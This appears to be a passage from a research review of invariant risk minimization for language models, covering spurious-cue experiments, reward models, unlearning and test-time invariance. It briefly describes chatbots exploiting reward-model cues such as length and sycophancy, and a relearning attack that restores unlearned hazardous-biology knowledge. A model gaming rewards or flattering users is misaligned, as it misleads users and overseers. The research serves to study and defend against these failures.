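Two further experiments used less artificial cues. In the first, Grunenwald and colleagues used short biographies labeled with a profession, pairing a profession whose biographies mostly describe men with one whose biographies mostly describe women. The model did not receive gender as a separate input but could infer it from names and pronouns. The share of people with the typical gender for their profession was 99% and 80% in the training environments and 0% in the test environment.

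Average test accuracy across ten pairs of professions was 43% with ERM and 79% with IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (from 28% to 72%) than for dissimilar ones (from 58% to 85%), because ERM relied more on gender when the rest of the text was less informative. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM only raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, still slightly worse than guessing.

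The link between gender and profession is real, but the researchers set its strength by resampling and made 25% of the training labels wrong. In a supplementary run with six professions, ERM alone reached 71% after the reversal, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue.

The second experiment inserted actors' names into 5% of a set of film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. DistilBERT may already associate these names with certain kinds of film, so they carry more meaning than "moon" or "sun". The table shows accuracy on three versions of each test review.

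| Version of the review | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No name inserted | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM's accuracy depended much less on the name on average, but it was about four points lower on unaltered reviews. A misleading name still lowered IRM's accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews, and it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on positive reviews, so for positive reviews the model had begun to use the name in reverse. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) left average accuracy about the same as ERM's (74.5% against 73.9%) but removed only about a fifth of the sensitivity to names.

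The suitable λ varied widely within this paper. It was 100 for the planted words and 1,000 for the biographies, while for the actors' names only values of 25 or less avoided lowering average accuracy.

These experiments are good evidence that IRMv1 can remove a varying cue from the features of a pretrained model. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the whole model. A linear layer with 768 weights cannot memorize 80,000 reviews, but a large network can fit its training data so well that the penalty disappears. The researchers also knew what the cue was and built the environments around it. They propose studying naturally occurring environments and full fine-tuning next.

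### Earlier results with full fine-tuning

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, had already fine-tuned a complete model, BERT, with IRMv1. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Datasets for this task contain well-known cues that let a model do well without reading the first sentence. For instance, negation in the second sentence often signals a contradiction.

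On a toy version of the task with sentences of one or two letters, IRM scored 100% after the cue reversed, while ERM scored 0%. The gains shrank as the task became more realistic.

Dranker and colleagues first added a marker to real sentences that matched the label in 70% and 90% of the training examples. When the marker was always wrong at test time, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%, compared with 88.9% for a model trained without markers. IRM recovered a little under half of the points ERM lost to the marker.

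They then turned to cues already in the data. To create environments, they trained a second model on the cue alone and mixed examples so that this model was right on 70% of the cue-bearing examples in one environment and 90% in the other. On examples where the second sentence alone was misleading, accuracy rose from 62.6% with ERM to 65.1% with IRM. On examples where word overlap between the sentences was misleading, the score rose from 62.7 to 64.1. Both gains are similar to or smaller than the variation between IRM's training runs. IRM also lost one to two points on examples without the cue, and it did no better than ERM on two outside test sets built to expose such cues.

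These results may differ from the DistilBERT results because ERM gained little by relying on the planted marker, which left IRM little to correct. BERT can do this task with about 90% accuracy, while the marker was right only 80% of the time. In the DistilBERT experiments, label noise made the content less predictive of the label.

Dranker and colleagues also found that IRM lost its advantage when the cue was weak or rare, or when there was less training data. For word overlap, IRM beat ERM only with the largest training set, about 245,000 examples. In experiments with less data, some IRM runs collapsed to near-random predictions even on the training set, so a user could notice this failure without test data.

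Other results on text are similarly mixed. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM showed no consistent advantage on the language tasks in the WILDS benchmark. *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) applied IRM Games to models that predict missing or upcoming words, giving each environment its own output layer on top of a shared model. Peyrard and colleagues chose IRM Games because it requires few changes to a language model's structure. Grunenwald and colleagues report that the benefits were clearer in controlled tests of removing a bias than on broad collections of text. Zhang and colleagues question whether a method with separate output layers learns a single invariant predictor.

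### Why the environments decide the outcome

IRM can remove a cue only if the cue's reliability differs between environments. Genres of text differ in vocabulary and style, but negation may signal a contradiction equally strongly in all of them. If so, the IRM penalty does not keep a model from relying on negation.

The useful relationship also has to stay the same across environments. A benchmark by Tan and colleagues shows how easily a natural choice of environments can violate this. They combined texts from two sources for each of three tasks, which were detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting death from hospital notes, and detecting hate speech. During training, positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and at test time this imbalance was reversed. A model that recognizes the source can use it to predict labels in training, but the same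 cue is misleading at test time.

| Method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The numbers are accuracies in the worst group after the reversal. IRM was barely better than ERM. Downsampling, which discards examples until both sources have the same mix of labels, outperformed both methods.

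One possible reason IRM struggles when each source is an environment is that the sources have different shares of positive labels. Suppose that 80% of labels are positive in one source and 20% in the other, and that in both sources a certain phrase is three times as common in positive texts as in negative ones. A text with that phrase is then positive with a probability of 92% in the first source and 43% in the second. The phrase is equally informative in both sources, but no single predicted probability is right for both, so the IRM constraint discourages the model from using it. Better environments would each contain both sources and have the same overall share of positive labels, but differ in how source and label are related.

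Confounding raises a similar problem. In the DistilBERT experiments, the hidden variable always had the same effect on the label, and only the inserted word's accuracy varied. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that IRM fails if the hidden variable's effect on the label varies instead, because there is then no stable relationship to find. The best prediction from the text can change even if only the hidden variable's frequency changes.

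Suitable environments alone do not ensure large gains from IRM. In their 2021 study, Dranker and colleagues built all their environments around the strength of a known cue, and the gains on natural cues were still small. Grunenwald and colleagues incorrectly describe this study as using genres as environments, and contrast it with better results from environments built around a known bias.

Building environments this way also weakens the case for IRM, which is attractive because people can use it without knowing which feature is spurious. Someone who knows the cue well enough to vary its strength can often balance the data directly, as downsampling does. IRM is more useful when the environments happen to differ in the strength of a cue that nobody has identified, and the text experiments have hardly tested that situation.

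### Reward models that learn the wrong cues

Chatbot developers often use a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. The chatbot then learns to give answers with a high predicted reward, and it can exploit any spurious feature the reward model relies on. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) lists several such features, including an answer's length and its agreement with the user's opinion (sycophancy).

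IRMv1 would fit this setting with almost no change. A standard reward model scores both answers and uses the difference, z, as the logit of the probability p that people prefer the first one. The penalty is again the squared average of the derivative z · (p − Y) in each environment. Suppose that the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 75% in another, and that a reward model uses only length. Pooled training gives the longer answer a 67.5% chance of winning, so z is about 0.73. The average derivative is then +0.055 in the first dataset and −0.055 in the second, so the penalty is nonzero in both.

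But the better answer may also win more often in one dataset than in the other because the annotators there were more careful. The penalty would then count against quality as well as length. Unequal label noise causes the same problem in classification, and preference data seem likely to have such noise.

No published reward model seems to have been trained with the IRMv1 penalty. Recent work has a similar aim but uses other techniques. *Beyond Reward Hacking* adds a causal regularizer to reward training, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to reduce reliance on length and style. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested its method on answers that flatter the user but are wrong. The method was often more accurate than both a standard reward model and an earlier method called InfoRM,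 even when much of the training data was contaminated with the bias. These results suggest that developers can reduce a reward model's reliance on such cues, but they are not evidence about IRM.

### Unlearning that survives later fine-tuning

Researchers have used the IRMv1 penalty directly in unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained language model, such as hazardous biology. Later fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back, even if the new task has nothing to do with it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, treat a fine-tuning task as an environment and minimize

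unlearning loss + λ · (d/dw R(w · Φ) at w = 1)²,

where R is the model's risk on a dataset unrelated to the unwanted knowledge. They mostly used GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

They added the penalty to two existing unlearning methods. NPO treats the unwanted texts as negative examples, and RMU pushes the model's internal representations of those texts toward random vectors. The table shows how often Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, answered questions about hazardous biology *incorrectly*, so higher numbers mean better unlearning. The middle column is an average over six fine-tuning tasks, measured at three points during each. The last column gives the rate after an attack that retrains the model on 60 of the texts it was supposed to forget.

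| Method | Before fine-tuning | During unrelated fine-tuning | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36% | 37% | |
| NPO | 52% | 47% | 37% |
| NPO with the penalty | 56% | 56% | 50% |
| RMU | 68% | 42% | 36% |
| RMU with the penalty | 68% | 65% | 54% |

The penalty preserved almost all of RMU's effect under unrelated fine-tuning, including on five tasks not used in the unlearning, whereas most of the effect was lost without it. The model's general knowledge score barely changed with RMU and fell by about one point with NPO. Sharpness-aware training, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights, worked even better than the penalty against the attack, keeping the error rate at 60% with RMU and 54% with NPO.

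The penalty also did well on a set of news articles. When a model had unlearned the articles with NPO alone, fine-tuning raised its verbatim recall score from 2.5 to 57.3, nearly back to the original 58.4. With the penalty, the score stayed at zero. Factual knowledge of the articles was harder to suppress. Its score after fine-tuning was 48.7 with the penalty and 65.0 with NPO alone. On Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, the method protected as well as TAR, which simulates later tampering during training, and took about two hours instead of five days.

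These results are useful, but IRM's theory does not explain them well. With one dataset there are no environments to compare, so the penalty requires only that multiplying all of the model's outputs by a single number would not improve its predictions on math problems. Fine-tuning can still change the model in many other ways, and it evidently did, since the models learned the new tasks about as well with the penalty as without it. Wang and colleagues also used three datasets as environments, which is closer to IRM, but the results were slightly worse (64% instead of 65% for RMU, and 52% instead of 56% for NPO). They suggest that optimization is harder with several datasets.

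They explain the result by comparing directions in the space of the model's weights. After NPO, fine-tuning moved the weights partly back along the path that unlearning had taken (a cosine of −0.41). With the penalty, the two directions were almost perpendicular (0.09). This comparison describes what changed but doesn't explain why the penalty changed it. The main comparisons also lack a model trained on the math problems during unlearning without the penalty, so they don't show whether the benefit comes from the penalty or from the extra data.

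### Comparing a model's answers across contexts

Lopez-Paz proposes moving the search for invariance from training to the moment when a language model answers a question. The context of the question takes the place of the environment. The procedure in *Against All Likelihood* has four steps and an optional fifth:

1. Receive a question.
2. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
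3. Have the model answer the question from each of these perspectives.
4. Ask the model what all the answers have in common, and use that as the final answer.
5. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the result.

For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. Self-consistency, an existing technique, asks the same question repeatedly and takes a majority vote. The new procedure deliberately changes the context and keeps only what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

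Lopez-Paz expects this to work better than IRM did for classifiers because a language model can show its reasoning. A classifier that outputs "waterbird" doesn't reveal whether it used the bird or the water behind it. A written chain of reasoning may reveal this, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The paper contains no experiments, and Lopez-Paz acknowledges serious limits. Comparing too many perspectives may leave only an empty statement that nobody would dispute. More importantly, the perspectives all come from one model, so they are not independent. If the training data contain the same error everywhere, every perspective will repeat it. Lopez-Paz suggests using other models, retrieved documents or real experiments to catch such errors.

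The proposal is also weaker than IRM because it has no labels at test time. IRM looks for a stable relationship between features and known labels, and its risk term rules out predictors that are stable but useless. The test-time procedure can only check whether the answers agree. A false answer that the model gives in every context would pass, much as "always predict 0" passes the invariance constraint when the risk term is missing. The proposal seems better suited to detecting answers that depend on the wording of the question than to establishing which answers are true.

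### Does scale make invariance unnecessary?

The main objection Lopez-Paz considers is the scaling hypothesis, that enough data would make a separate principle of invariance unnecessary. Lopez-Paz notes that the physicist Eugene Wigner similarly conceded that laws of nature would matter less if we had a complete description of all the events we will ever encounter. Lopez-Paz replies that no dataset is complete in this sense, because the world keeps producing new environments.

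More data of the same kind doesn't help, since pooled regression in the two-input example relies on the spurious feature X₂ no matter how much data it is trained on. Lopez-Paz makes the same point about text. If a training set repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a model that learns the training set's statistics correctly will reproduce the claim. A reader would notice that encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers all contradict the one source that makes it.

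The scaling hypothesis is more convincing as a claim about the variety of training environments. A model trained on many environments could learn to recognize which one it is in and adjust its predictions. In the two-input example, such a model would use X₂ while it is reliable, with a risk of about 0.45 at s = 10, and switch to X₁ when it detected interference with X₂. It would then do better than IRM, which ignores X₂ everywhere and has a risk of 5. The text experiments don't show how often large models manage this, since BERT and DistilBERT are tiny by 2026 standards. But the strategy works only if the input contains some sign that the environment has changed and the model has learned what that sign means. If an intervention holds X₂ at a value that looks ordinary, a single example contains no such sign, and a model that relies on X₂ will be wrong without warning.
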